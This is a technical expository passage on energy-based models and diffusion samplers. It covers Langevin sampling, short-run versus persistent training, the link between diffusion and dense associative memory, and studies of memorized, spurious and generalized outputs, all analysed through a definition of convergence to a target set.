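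A single number x with energy x²/2 has the standard bell curve as its Boltzmann distribution. If ε is 0.1, each step shrinks x by 0.5% and adds a random number of typical size 0.1. Without the random number, a run that starts at 3 is at 0.02 after 1,000 steps and keeps approaching zero. With it, each run keeps moving, but the distribution across many runs settles where the shrinking and the noise balance, at a variance of 1.0025, very close to the bell curve's variance of 1.

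The difference between sampling and descending is much larger for images, which have thousands of dimensions. If an image has 3,072 numbers, each with energy x²/2, the minimum total energy is zero, but a typical sample has a total energy of about 1,536 and samples almost never have less than 200. Plain descent goes to the lowest point, while the sampler's target set is a thin shell around it.

Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026), in *Energy Generative Modeling*, compared the two procedures on one learned energy, trained on points in eight clusters. Without noise, the states matched the data best at about step 50 of 200, then collapsed onto eight single points. With noise, they matched the model's distribution by about step 100 and still did at step 200. The paper also proves that any measure of distance from the target distribution can increase under noise-free descent, because descent moves the states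 away from that distribution even if they already match it exactly.

The noise also connects these models to the networks of the previous section. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (Hess and Morris, 2025) treats such a sampler as an associative memory with real-valued states and added noise. As the noise shrinks to zero, the sampler behaves more and more like the noise-free memory, and its states concentrate at the points where the energy is flat.

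A run can converge slowly even when its noise is the correct size. To move from one valley of the energy to another, it must cross the barrier between them by chance, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the barrier's height. In practice, runs that start in different places tend to stay in different valleys.

### Sampling runs of 100 steps

Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, deliberately trained image models with sampling runs far too short to reach the Boltzmann distribution. (MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is the general name for this kind of sampling.) For every weight update, they started a batch of states from uniform random noise, took a fixed number of Langevin steps, usually 100, and used the results in the gradient as if they were samples from that distribution.

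After training, the same 100 steps from fresh noise produced realistic faces. On face images of 64 × 64 pixels, the model had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 23.0, compared with 32.7 and 79.1 for two standard generators of the time. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

The paper describes the result as "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" and proposes keeping the 100-step sampler as an image generator and discarding the probability distribution. The statistical justification is that training stops when the two averages in the gradient are equal. Since the second average now comes from 100-step runs, the outputs of those runs then match the real data in the features that the gradient measures. The learned energy only guides the run, which never reaches that energy's Boltzmann distribution.

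The output also depends strongly on the starting noise. Gradually blending one noise image into another changed the resulting face smoothly, and a given photograph could be reconstructed by searching for a noise image that led to it. If the run had converged, its output would not depend on its starting point. Unlike a Hopfield network, which maps many damaged patterns to one stored pattern, this sampler maps different noise images to different faces.

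The number of sampling steps per run during training determined how steep the energy became. In models trained on small photographs, the average size of the gradient along a run was 7.78 with 5 steps and 0.49 with 100 steps. The product of this average and the number of steps stayed between 38 and 49 across the six run lengths tested. Training apparently set the slope so that a run covered the distance from noise to images in the steps available.

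### Long runs and oversaturated images

*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper first circulated in 2019, tested what happens when the run continues, using long runs that started from real photographs of flowers. In a model trained with 100 steps from noise, the photographs turned into oversaturated images with much lower energy than any realistic picture. The earlier models it examined had the same defect, including one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

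Starting the sampling run from photographs directly tests whether the dynamics are attracted to them. A long run from noise that ends badly may never have come near a good image, but these runs began at real photographs and moved away from them. Pham describes successful training as moving the data points to local minima of the energy. In these models, the photographs were not at local minima, because the energy continued to decrease past them.

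The same effect appears in two-dimensional examples, where one can plot the whole energy. The outputs of 100-step runs had nearly the right distribution, but the learned density was sharply concentrated and very different from the true one. Good outputs at the usual stopping time are therefore weak evidence of where the energy's low points are.

### An apparent target and a true attractor

The realistic images that the 100-step sampler produces are a transient stage. If the sampler kept running, it would leave them and move toward its attractor, a set of unwanted oversaturated images. Someone who saw only the 100-step outputs would say that the sampler converges on realistic images, because it starts from a huge range of noise images and ends in a small set.

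Whether this sampler fits Flint's definition depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the image and the update rule, the realistic images are not a target set, because the system has no tendency to stay there, though the oversaturated images may well be one. Flint, however, takes the state to be that of the whole computer, including the step counter. The loop halts at step 100, after which a realistic image in memory no longer changes. Under that description, the halted states with realistic images in memory are a target set, as the definition requires.

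The clause about disturbances then becomes the decisive part of the definition. Nijkamp and colleagues found that the runs of such models follow nearly straight paths from noise to image. If the image were replaced with fresh noise at step 90, the remaining ten steps would probably cover only about a tenth of the distance from noise to image. If a finished photograph were inserted at step 50, the remaining 50 steps would probably push it towards oversaturation. Both predictions are inferred from the shape of the paths, not measured. Flint's √2 program corrects such interference before it halts because it stops when the slope at its current estimate is nearly zero, whereas the image sampler stops after 100 steps, whatever the image looks like.

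One can test any system that seems to converge by running it well past its usual stopping time, or by starting it inside the supposed target set, and checking whether it stays there.

### Training that creates a true attractor

The flower study also trained models that pass this test. Training used 500 Langevin steps per weight update, with noise matched to the scale of variation in the images. It also used persistent chains, in which each run begins where an earlier run ended. The study kept a bank of 10,000 images from these runs and continued 100 of them at each update. Starting from noise every time would have needed about 20,000 steps per update. In these models, long runs that started from photographs still produced images that looked like flowers.

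Nijkamp and colleagues also mapped the basins of one such energy function by checking which low-energy images the sampler could travel between. The basins contained recognisable groups of similar flowers. This landscape is much closer to a Hopfield network's, though each basin holds a group of related images instead of one stored pattern.

The noise was essential. With too little of it, runs that continued from earlier ones easily reached states with lower energy than the data. Training therefore flattened the energy until it was almost constant, which left no attractors.

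Persistent training also has a weakness that appears when the sampler starts from noise after training. *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models* (Zhang, Tan and Ou, 2023) compared training methods on whether real images stay realistic in long runs and, separately, whether noise turns into realistic images. One of these methods, from *Learning Energy-Based Models by Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2020), trains a sequence of energies on images with different amounts of added noise.

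| Where runs start during training | Real images stay realistic | Noise becomes realistic images |
|---|---|---|
| Where earlier runs ended | Yes | No |
| Real images | No | No |
| Noise | No | Yes |
| Mostly earlier runs, sometimes noise | No | Yes |
| Real images with added noise (Gao and colleagues) | Mixed | Yes |
| Earlier runs, with energies for many noise levels (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |

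Flint's definition requires a sampler to reach good images from a broad range of starting states and to stay at them. Models trained on runs from noise meet only the first requirement, and persistently trained models meet only the second. Zhang and colleagues met both on small images, such as handwritten digits, by learning a single energy function over images and noise levels. Their sampler can raise the noise level to cross an energy barrier and then lower it.

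Even a model that keeps real images stable can have the relative depths of its valleys wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained a persistent model on 1,000 numbers, of which 750 lay near −2 and 250 near 2. The learned energy had a valley at each place, but the one at −2 was shallower despite holding three times as much data. Its energy was even higher than at 1, where there were no data. Runs from noise ended near −2 and 2 in the wrong proportions, and in some repetitions of the training the other valley was the shallower one. This happened because sampling runs almost never crossed between the valleys, so training never compared their depths. This is a serious failure for a probability model, but under Flint's definition it is harmless if the target set contains both valleys, since each still attracts nearby states.

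### Long-run stability in recent models

Gao and colleagues ran a much longer test than most, and their images were still realistic after 100,000 sampling steps, with an FID of 24.9. However, the run consisted of 100 steps at each of 1,000 noise levels, so each image spent only 100 steps under any one energy function.

*Energy Matching* (Balcerak, Amiranashvili and colleagues, 2025) showed that a little extra training can turn a transient into something more stable. It used one energy function for the whole run, without any noise level as an input. The first phase, of 145,000 weight updates, trained the energy's slope to carry noise to real images along straight paths, arriving at time 1. With only this training, the model produced good small photographs at time 1, but quality fell sharply when the sampler ran longer, because there was no valley to hold the images. The second phase, of only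 2,000 updates, added the maximum-likelihood gradient described above. After it, quality levelled off by time 3.25, with an FID of 3.34. The best earlier model of this type in the comparison scored 8.61.

A run to time 3.25 took 325 steps. This shows that the model no longer overshoots at time 1, but it is a far shorter test than the long runs that revealed the older models' flaws. *Energy Matching* and *Equilibrium Matching* (2025) are two of several recent attempts to use a single landscape for the whole run.

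Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, applied the older style of training, in which the model learns from its own samples, to ImageNet images of 256 × 256 pixels. The model works on a compressed version of each image. They trained it with sampling runs of 40 steps and varied the run length after training. Precision measures how many generated images resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety of real images the model reproduces.

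| Sampling steps | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3.82 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 4.72 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The best FID came at 60 steps, 50% more than in training. It was better than the 9.62 of a diffusion model of similar size when neither model used a common technique for sharpening outputs. Beyond 60 steps, individual images kept improving, but the images as a group became less varied. The paper shows two examples up to step 120, a snail and a lemon, and both became sharper and more typical of their class.

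This differs from the drift to oversaturated images, since the state stays among recognisable pictures, at least for three times the training length. It also shows that good sampling and strong convergence can conflict. A sampler that narrows its outputs to the most typical snails is a worse model of the variety of snails, but it fits Flint's definition better because it moves to a smaller target set. The settings favour convergence because the sampler multiplies the gradient by 500 but adds noise of size 0.05, where the Langevin formula would require about 32, so most of the movement is descent.

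Energy-based models remain difficult to train stably. According to *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026), a mathematical study of a simplified energy-based model, when training uses persistent chains, the samples often start to lag behind the changing energy, which biases the finished model in ways that are hard to control.

### Changing the target

The image model of Lee and colleagues is easy to retarget. The network takes a class label along with the image, and changing the label changes the energy it assigns to that image, while the weights and the sampling loop stay the same. In the tests, only the first 5,000 runs started from noise. Later runs started from stored results of earlier ones, with a new label chosen at random, so a run that had to produce a lemon could start from a picture of a snail.

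A user can also combine targets by adding their energies. This multiplies the probabilities, so the total energy is low only for images that suit all of the targets. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model to place an object at a given position in a simple scene, then added the energies for several positions. A separate classifier judged the result correct in 96% of scenes with one object, 77% with two and 27% with three. The model therefore converges much less robustly on three combined targets than on one.

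The sampler also has more duality than a Hopfield network, because the network and the loop are separate from the image. The sampler may be able to repair a disturbed image if the energy has a valley near the disturbed image and enough steps remain. Changing the network's weights changes the energy landscape, and the sampler will follow the new slopes.

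## How a diffusion sampler turns noise into data

An energy-based model needs samples from itself to train, and most of its problems come from sampling runs that are too short. A diffusion model trains without sampling from itself. It trains on real images with a known amount of noise added, and learns only to estimate the original images. The sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves the state towards the network's current estimate, while a preset schedule lowers the noise level to zero.

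### Noising and denoising

Let y be a training image, written as a list of n numbers. The noising process produces

x = y + σz,

where z is a list of n random numbers from a bell curve with variance 1, and σ is the noise level. With a small σ, x looks like a grainy photograph, and with a large σ it looks like static. (Many published models also shrink y as they add noise. After a rescaling, the formulas below hold for them too.)

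At each training step, a program picks an image y, a noise level σ and some noise z, and gives the network σ and the noisy image x. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between y and the network's output, D(x, σ). Dieleman notes in his blog post *Perspectives on diffusion* that the network could equally well predict z, because x and σ are enough to convert one prediction into the other.

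Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image x. The squared error is smallest when the network outputs their average, with each image weighted by its probability given x. If x is a photograph with a little noise, this average is close to the original. If x is almost pure static, the average is a blur of the whole training set, so applying the network once cannot produce a sharp picture.

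The estimate also gives the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images at level σ. For a single training image y, the density of x is a bell curve around y, and the gradient of its logarithm is (y − x)/σ². Averaging over all the images that could lie behind x replaces y with D:

s(x, σ) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ².

The score therefore points from the noisy image towards the best estimate of the clean one. It equals minus the gradient of the energy. The constant Z drops out because multiplying a density by a constant does not change the gradient of its logarithm.

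Training covers many noise levels because no single level is good enough. According to Dieleman, low noise makes the score hard to estimate in regions with little data. High noise spreads the data out and solves that problem, but the network then learns the score of a badly distorted distribution. Sampling therefore starts at a high noise level and ends at a low one.

### Stochastic and deterministic samplers

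Suppose the next step lowers the noise variance σ² by a small amount δ. The stochastic sampler updates the state by

x ← x + δ s(x, σ) + √δ z,

with fresh random numbers z at each step. The deterministic sampler, which in its continuous form is the probability-flow equation, uses half the push and no new noise:

x ← x + ½ δ s(x, σ).

If the score is exact and the steps are tiny, the states of both samplers at every noise level have the same distribution as real images with that much noise added, but individual runs differ. The deterministic sampler always turns the same starting noise into the same image, and running it backwards recovers the noise from the image.

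Practical samplers take larger steps. Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, describe two common ones. The deterministic sampler DDIM goes from level σ to a lower level σ′ by

x ← D + (σ′/σ)(x − D).

A step from σ = 10 to σ = 8 closes 20% of the gap between the state and the estimate. The stochastic sampler DDPM closes 36% of the gap, as if it were stepping to noise level 6.4, and then adds new noise of size 4.8. The result has noise level 8 because the variances add: 6.4² + 4.8² = 8².

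### A training set of two points

For a finite training set, the best possible denoiser has an exact formula:

D(x, σ) = Σ y · softmax(−|x − y|² / 2σ²), summed over the training points.

The softmax gives most of the weight to the points nearest to x, and σ determines how strongly it favours them.

*The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (Ambrogioni, 2023) uses a training set of two points on a line, −1 and +1. The formula then reduces to D = tanh(x/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. For x = 0.5 and σ = 3, the weights are 0.53 for the point at +1 and 0.47 for the point at −1, so the estimate is 0.06, close to the midpoint. At σ = 0.5, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the estimate is 0.96. If the clean value was −1, the noise must have moved it by 1.5, which is half a standard deviation at σ = 3 but three standard deviations at σ = 0.5.

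A DDIM run of three steps from x = 2 goes as follows.

| Noise level σ | State x | Estimate D |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0.995 | |

The state first moves towards the midpoint and turns towards +1 only in the last step. Because D always has the same sign as x, this sampler never carries the state across zero. If its steps are small enough, every positive start ends near +1 and every negative start near −1. Three steps are too few for some starts. For example, a run from 0.5 on the same schedule ends at only 0.67. With the stochastic sampler, the added noise can push the state across zero while σ is still large, so the start doesn't determine where the state ends.

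The landscape changes shape at σ = 1. Above that level, the estimate equals the state only at x = 0, and every state is pulled towards that point. Below it, zero becomes unstable and a stable balance point appears on each side, at about ±0.96 when σ² is 0.5 and approaching ±1 as the noise falls. At the transition, a tiny random difference determines which point the run will reach, and Ambrogioni conjectures that the variety of a model's outputs depends on sampling this region properly. Image models seem to have such transitions too. In earlier experiments that Ambrogioni's paper reviews, image quality hardly dropped when the sampler skipped the highest noise levels and started from a suitable bell curve, as long as it did not start below a critical noise level.

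### The match with dense associative memory

Suppose every training point has length 1, so that |x − y|² = |x|² − 2x·y + 1. The terms |x|² and 1 are the same for all the points and cancel in the softmax, which leaves

D(x, σ) = Σ y · softmax(x·y / σ²).

This is the update rule that Ramsauer and colleagues gave for a dense associative memory with real-valued neurons, with the sharpness β equal to 1/σ². Ambrogioni (2023), in *In search of dispersed memories*, derived the corresponding match between energies. Up to a positive factor and a constant, the energy whose slope the sampler follows is

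E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β x·y) + ½|x|²,

which is the energy of that memory. In the two-point example, β rises from 0.11 at σ = 3 to 4 at σ = 0.5. If the training points differ in length, or the noising process is of another common type, the match is exact only in the limit as σ approaches zero. In that limit the two systems have the same fixed points, and so the same storage capacity.

With a perfect denoiser, then, a diffusion sampler is a memory that grows sharper as it runs. It differs from an ordinary dense associative memory in three ways:

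- An associative memory keeps β fixed, while the sampler keeps changing it. A memory with β fixed at 0.11 would settle at 0 in the two-point example, which is not a stored pattern.
- The stochastic sampler adds noise at every step. Ambrogioni argues that this makes no difference to where the run ends, because the growing β suppresses the random fluctuations.
- The sampler stops when σ reaches zero, at a time that the schedule sets in advance. An associative memory can run indefinitely.

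*Memory in Plain Sight* (Hoover, Strobelt and colleagues, 2023) calls the final image a "contrived fixed point", because it is fixed only in the sense that no further operation changes it. The energy proof for Hopfield networks depends on a single landscape that the state can only descend. In a diffusion sampler, the landscape changes over time, so the energy of a state can rise even if the state does not move. The paper describes diffusion as an associative memory that gives up this guarantee and relies on a well-designed schedule instead. The sampler therefore also needs to know its current step in the schedule. To denoise an image with an unknown amount of noise, a user has to guess which step it belongs to or start from the first step, where the large early updates will probably carry it to a distant minimum.

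The match holds for the perfect denoiser of a finite training set, which would reproduce only training images. Trained networks usually produce new images as well.

### Descent on the distance to the data

The landscape keeps changing, so it isn't obvious that the whole run descends any single function. Permenter and Yuan propose that it descends the squared distance from the state to the data manifold, the thin region of image space where real images lie. If f(x) is half this squared distance, its gradient is x minus the nearest point on the manifold, so a step of gradient descent on f moves the state part of the way to that point. DDIM moves the state part of the way to D. If D were exactly the nearest point, DDIM would be gradient descent on f with a step size of 1 − σ′/σ.

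D only approximates the nearest point on the manifold, so the theorem assumes that its error is at most a fixed fraction η < 1 of the distance to the manifold whenever √n σ is within a constant factor of that distance. The run must also start at a distance of √n σ, and the schedule must lower σ slowly enough that √n σ stays within that factor of the distance despite the errors. With η = 0.2, a step from σ = 10 to σ = 8 shrinks the distance to between 76% and 84% of its previous value, compared with 80% for a perfect denoiser.

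Permenter and Yuan justify the error assumption differently at each end of the run. At low noise, the nearest point on the manifold to a noisy image is very close to the original image, which the denoiser tries to return. This is because almost all random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. At high noise, the state is so far from the data that any average of real images approximates the nearest one well enough. In most practical models, the initial distance is 50 to 100 times the diameter of the training set. The paper has no proof for the levels in between, where a state may lie halfway between two images. But in 10,000 DDIM runs on small photographs, the perfect denoiser's estimate stayed close to the nearest training image relative to the state's distance from the data.

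Interpreting sampling as descent on distance to the data fails in the two-point example. The distance from the state to the nearer training point falls from 1.00 to 0.19, rises to 0.26, and then falls to 0.005. The perpendicular-noise argument doesn't apply on a line, and the noise level is a poor guide to the distance there. Descent on distance therefore depends on high-dimensional data and a good schedule, and the sampling formula alone doesn't guarantee it.

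Descent on distance also doesn't determine where on the manifold the run ends. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) derives a formula for the log density near a smooth manifold at low noise. The largest term that varies with the state x is −distance²/(2σ²), where distance is measured from x to the manifold. The density of the data along the manifold adds only a smaller correction. At σ = 0.1, moving from distance 5 to distance 4 raises the log density by 450, while moving along the manifold to a place where real images are 1,000 times as common raises it by only about 7. Near the end of a run, the score therefore mostly moves the state towards the manifold and only weakly towards more typical images.

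### The most probable images

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) tested what a sampler would find if it searched for the most probable image. They ran an ordinary sampler down to a chosen noise level, then continued with the stochastic update but left out its random term. The state then gets the full push δ s along the gradient of the log density, with no noise to balance it.

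Suppose the data are single numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and sampling starts at σ² = 99, where a typical noisy value is 10. The deterministic sampler, with its half push, takes 10 to 1, which is a typical data value. The full push without noise takes 10 to 0.1, close to the peak of the density. If the full push did this to every number in an image, the image would be almost uniformly grey.

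The experiments on trained image models agree with this calculation. Runs that stopped adding noise early gave blank images. Those that stopped at moderate noise levels gave pictures like cartoon drawings, although the training sets contained no cartoons, and those that stopped near the end gave blurry photographs. On small photographs, none of 512 ordinary samples at each noise level was as probable as the image from the noise-free run. In practice, an ordinary sampler never returns images this probable.

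Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised the probability the model assigned to them, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 images, the log density had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the picture, measured by the size of its compressed file, and simpler images were more probable.

The formula for the density near a manifold suggests why a blurry face can be more probable than a sharp photograph. It contains a term that grows as the data vary along fewer dimensions. At σ = 0.01, each missing dimension adds about 3.7 to the log density. A blurry face has far fewer details that can vary, so its probability is concentrated in fewer dimensions. This is an extrapolation, since the formula assumes a manifold with the same dimension everywhere. A sampler still almost always returns a sharp photograph because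 there are so many more of them.

The sampler does not maximise probability, and it would generate worse images if it did. This is a reason not to call it an optimizer of the model's density. It is still compatible with Flint's definition, which requires a small target set but not an objective function. Here the target set would be the region of typical images. Descent on the distance to the manifold fits this target set better than maximising density does, since every point on the manifold is at distance zero.

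### Scores that are not gradients

The true score is a gradient by definition, but ordinary training does not force the network's approximation to be one. A smooth function from n numbers to n numbers is a gradient only if a small change in input i affects output j exactly as much as the same small change in input j affects output i. The energy proof for Hopfield networks needs the same symmetry in the connection weights. *Score Shocks* (2026) proves that the true score has this symmetry at all noise levels, so any asymmetry in a trained network is approximation error.

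Vuong, McCann and Santos (2025) showed numerically in *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?* that the outputs of trained diffusion networks are not gradients, although the models generate good images. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026), which uses diffusion to simulate physical fields on a grid, measured the asymmetry and found it orders of magnitude below that of a random function but orders of magnitude above the numerical floor. *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) explains that adding up the score along a path from one state to another should show how much more probable the second state is, but with an imperfect score the answer depends on the path.

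In *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, Horvat and Pfister (2024) proved that a field can sample perfectly even if it is not the gradient of any function. Their example adds a push along the curves of equal density to the true score of a two-dimensional Gaussian, which makes the state circle the centre. The resulting field is not a gradient, because the function would have to increase all the way around a closed curve and still return to its starting value. The push only moves states between places of equal density, so the distribution at every noise level stays the same and the samples are still exact.

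A field can also be the gradient of the wrong function, and then its samples are wrong. Horvat and Pfister conclude that being a gradient is neither necessary nor sufficient for exact sampling. Instead, after removing any circling that doesn't change the distribution of samples, the remaining gradient part must equal the true score. Experiments with forcing a network to output a gradient have given mixed results. An early comparison by Tim Salimans and Jonathan Ho found similar image quality with and without the constraint, which requires extra computation.

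The asymmetry removes a proof of the convergence that Flint's definition requires, but the sampler may still converge. Even with the noise level fixed, no energy argument could rule out the state circling forever. In a real run, the schedule stops the sampler before this matters.

### Sampling on one fixed landscape

Some recent models remove the dependence on the schedule. *PotentialEP* (2026), a paper on training such models, points out that a network with a time input has not been trained for times beyond the schedule, whereas on a fixed landscape, continuing a run past its usual end only lets the state settle further.

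*Equilibrium Matching* trains a network f that takes a corrupted image as input, but not its noise level. The corrupted image is x = γy + (1 − γ)z, where y is the clean image and z is noise. The network learns to output (z − y)·c(γ), which points from the image towards the noise. The factor c(γ) is constant until γ = 0.8 and then falls linearly to zero at γ = 1, so the target output is zero at clean images. To generate an image, the sampler takes gradient-descent steps, x ← x − ηf(x), with step size η and f in place of the gradient.

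With c constant, this would be flow matching without a noise level. Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the velocity that leads from noise straight to an image. *Equilibrium Matching* compared the four combinations on a small model trained for 80 passes over ImageNet. The scores are FIDs, so lower is better.

| Length of the vector to learn | Network receives the noise level | Network does not |
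|---|---|---|
| Constant | 36.68 | 40.81 |
| Falls to zero at real images | 41.89 | 32.85 |

The two changes work only together. Removing the noise level from the input makes an ordinary flow model worse, and so does making the vector vanish at real images when the model still receives the noise level as input. A larger model with both changes, trained for longer, reached an FID of 1.90 on ImageNet images of 256 × 256 pixels, against 2.06 for a flow-matching model with the same architecture. The two models scored about the same on two other measures of quality.

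The sampler also behaves like an optimization procedure. With 250 steps, it worked well over a wide range of step sizes, while flow matching needed a step size of almost exactly 1/250 because its steps have to add up to the full length of the path. The sampler can also stop adaptively, as Flint's √2 program does. In one test on the small model, it stopped updating each image when the length of f fell below a threshold. This used 40% of the original computation, and the FID rose only from 32.85 to 33.79.

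*Equilibrium Matching* also proves that, for the best possible f on a finite training set, every training image is a fixed point that attracts nearby states when the factor c falls linearly from the start. This result describes an ideal network, which would store its training set as the perfect denoiser does. In the paper's experiments, images generated by the trained network differed from their nearest neighbours in the training set.

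Gradient descent has been proven to settle only for a variant in which the network defines an explicit energy and f is its exact gradient. That variant made worse images, with FIDs of 73 to 76 against 57.5 for the ordinary version at the same size, and 63.9 when its training started from a trained ordinary model. In the ordinary version, f is only approximately a gradient, with a measured asymmetry below 0.0004 and a curl, which measures how much the field circles, below 0.003. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that descending from random starts is not the same as sampling from the Boltzmann distribution of the energy. The images vary because of the starting noise and the shape of the landscape, and nothing guarantees that each kind of image appears as often as its energy would imply.

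### How a network can work without the noise level

The correct direction from a noisy image depends on its noise level, yet a network can work without being given that level. *The Geometry of Noise* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar, 2026) explains that in high dimensions the noise level can be inferred from the image itself. In an image of 3,072 numbers, the noise has a length of about 55.4 at σ = 1, with a spread of only 0.7, and about 61 at σ = 1.1, so the lengths hardly ever overlap. In an image of two numbers, the lengths would be about 1.25 and 1.38 with a spread of about 0.7, so they would overlap too much to tell the levels apart.

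They also identify the energy of such a model as minus the log density of noisy images when the noise level is random. This density grows without limit close to a real image because the noise can be arbitrarily light. The energy therefore has an infinitely deep well at each real image, and its slope becomes infinite there, so plain descent would be unstable. The network instead learns the slope multiplied by a factor that shrinks as fast as the slope grows, which keeps the product finite. In the simplest form of Equilibrium Matching, this factor is roughly the noise variance. Far from the data, a further correction can turn the path away from the direction of steepest descent, unless the dimension is high enough to reveal the noise level.

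Whether a noise-blind model works also depends on what it predicts. When the network predicts the noise, the sampler has to divide its output by the noise level, which magnifies any error without limit near the end of the run. Predicting the velocity avoids this division. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, earlier experiments found an FID of 40.90 for a noise-blind model that predicts the noise and 2.61 for noise-blind flow matching, which predicts the velocity.

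Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues reproduced the effect with data on two concentric circles, embedded in spaces of 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. In 2 dimensions, the blind velocity model and the blind noise-predicting model both failed. In 8 and 32, the velocity model generated clean circles, while the noise-predicting model scattered points around them. In 128, both succeeded. High dimension alone is not enough for noise prediction to work on photographs, though, since the blind noise-predicting model still failed on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions.

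Removing the noise level from the network's input does not by itself create an attractor. In blind flow matching, the learned velocity is not zero at a real image, so the state would pass through the image if the sampler did not stop it on time. In Equilibrium Matching, the learned vector shrinks to zero at real images, and the ideal field pulls nearby states back. Of the samplers in this section, Equilibrium Matching comes closest to having real images as a target set in Flint's sense without relying on a clock. However, its published scores come from 250-step runs, far shorter than the runs that revealed false attractors in earlier energy-based models.

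## What trained diffusion models converge to

With a perfect denoiser, a diffusion sampler would always end at a training image. In practice, diffusion models mostly produce new images, so they must converge to something else. To apply Flint's definition to them, we need to know whether their target set is a list of separate attractors, as in a Hopfield network, or a continuous region.

### Why new images require an imperfect fit

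According to *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025), a perfect denoiser copies training images because of positive feedback. The closer the state is to a training image, the more weight that image gets in the denoiser's average, and the more strongly the sampler pulls the state towards it. According to *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025), a perfect denoiser would avoid copying them only if the number of training images grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

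An image classifier can fit its training labels perfectly and still label new images well, but the diffusion denoiser with the lowest possible training loss produces copies of its training data. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) therefore distinguishes novelty, which means that the outputs are not copies, from fidelity, which means that they follow the distribution of real data. Pure static, for example, is novel but lacks fidelity. A trained model can have both only if it does not reach the minimum of its training loss, either because the network cannot represent the loss-minimizing denoiser or because training stopped before reaching it.

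The FID, the usual score for image quality, does not distinguish a model that converges to its training images from one that converges to new images. Marion and Wu trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and computed the FID against both the training images and unseen images. The two scores stayed almost equal even as the models went from producing new images to producing copies, because both sets of real images have nearly the same statistics.

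### Memorized, spurious and generalized images

Pham's thesis describes the most detailed attempt to sort the outputs. The experiments, first published in *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025), used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and photographs of churches. For each collection, Pham trained 38 models on training sets ranging from two images to the whole collection.

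Each model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on. If an image has its own basin of attraction, many runs should end at that image, so it should appear more than once. Pham called a generated image memorized if it was very close to a training image, spurious if it was not close to any training image but had a near-duplicate among the other generated images, and generalized if it was not close to any training image and had no near-duplicate.

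With few training images, the models produced almost only memorized images. For CIFAR-10, the memorized share began to fall at about 2,000 training images and levelled off at about 16,000, while the generalized share rose. Spurious images appeared during this transition, and their share peaked at about 4%, with 5,862 training images, then fell. One was an aeroplane with a large wing that no training image had. Another, from a model trained on clothing images, was a shirt with one sleeve, although the training shirts had two sleeves or none. The models generated exact duplicates of both.

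These images correspond to the spurious attractors of a Hopfield network. In an associative memory they are errors, but Pham argues that in a generative model they are the first signs that the model can produce something new. Pham does not claim that they cause this ability.

The classification has two weaknesses. Pham set the distance thresholds by hand after inspecting the images, and the method can find an attractor only if at least two runs end there. When Pham doubled the number of generated images, the spurious share at the peak rose from 4% to about 6%. Suppose a model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had ten million equally likely attractors. Among 200,000 generated images, only about 2% would have a duplicate, and the rest would count as generalized. So a lack of duplicates does not show whether a model converges to a very large number of separate attractors or to a continuous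 region.

### Basin volume and energy curvature

Pham also measured the landscape around individual images, which helps distinguish these two possibilities. To estimate the size of a basin, Pham added noise to a generated image, ran the deterministic sampler from the matching noise level, and checked whether the result was close to the original. Pham increased the noise until fewer than 16 of 20 attempts succeeded, then used the distance from the image to its noisiest recoverable version as the radius of a ball and reported the ball's volume.

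Memorized images had the largest basins when the training set was small. As the training set grew, their basins shrank towards the size of those of spurious images. Generalized images had almost no basin, so even a little noise made the sampler return a different image.

The order of the three types is more informative than the volumes, because in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a ball with a 1% larger radius has about 20 trillion times the volume. However, the order follows partly from the classification, since an image that many runs reach is likely to have a sizeable basin.

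Curvature measures how steeply the energy rises around an image. Pham added a tiny amount of noise to an image many times, collected the network's score at each point, and calculated how strongly the score pushes back in each direction. If the training set is a single point, the score pushes back equally in every direction, but if the data fill a curve, it pushes a state back onto the curve and not along it. The number of directions with almost no push is therefore roughly the number of ways an image can vary while its energy stays low.

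For the digits and the church photographs, generalized images clearly had more of these flat directions than memorized or spurious ones, though not at every training-set size. The difference was most visible at or after the peak in spurious images. The curvature at the training images fell consistently as the training set grew. With little data, each training image sits in its own sharp well, and with more data the wells merge into a smoother landscape.

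| Type of image | Close to a training image | Near-duplicate among the outputs | Basin volume | Energy around the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
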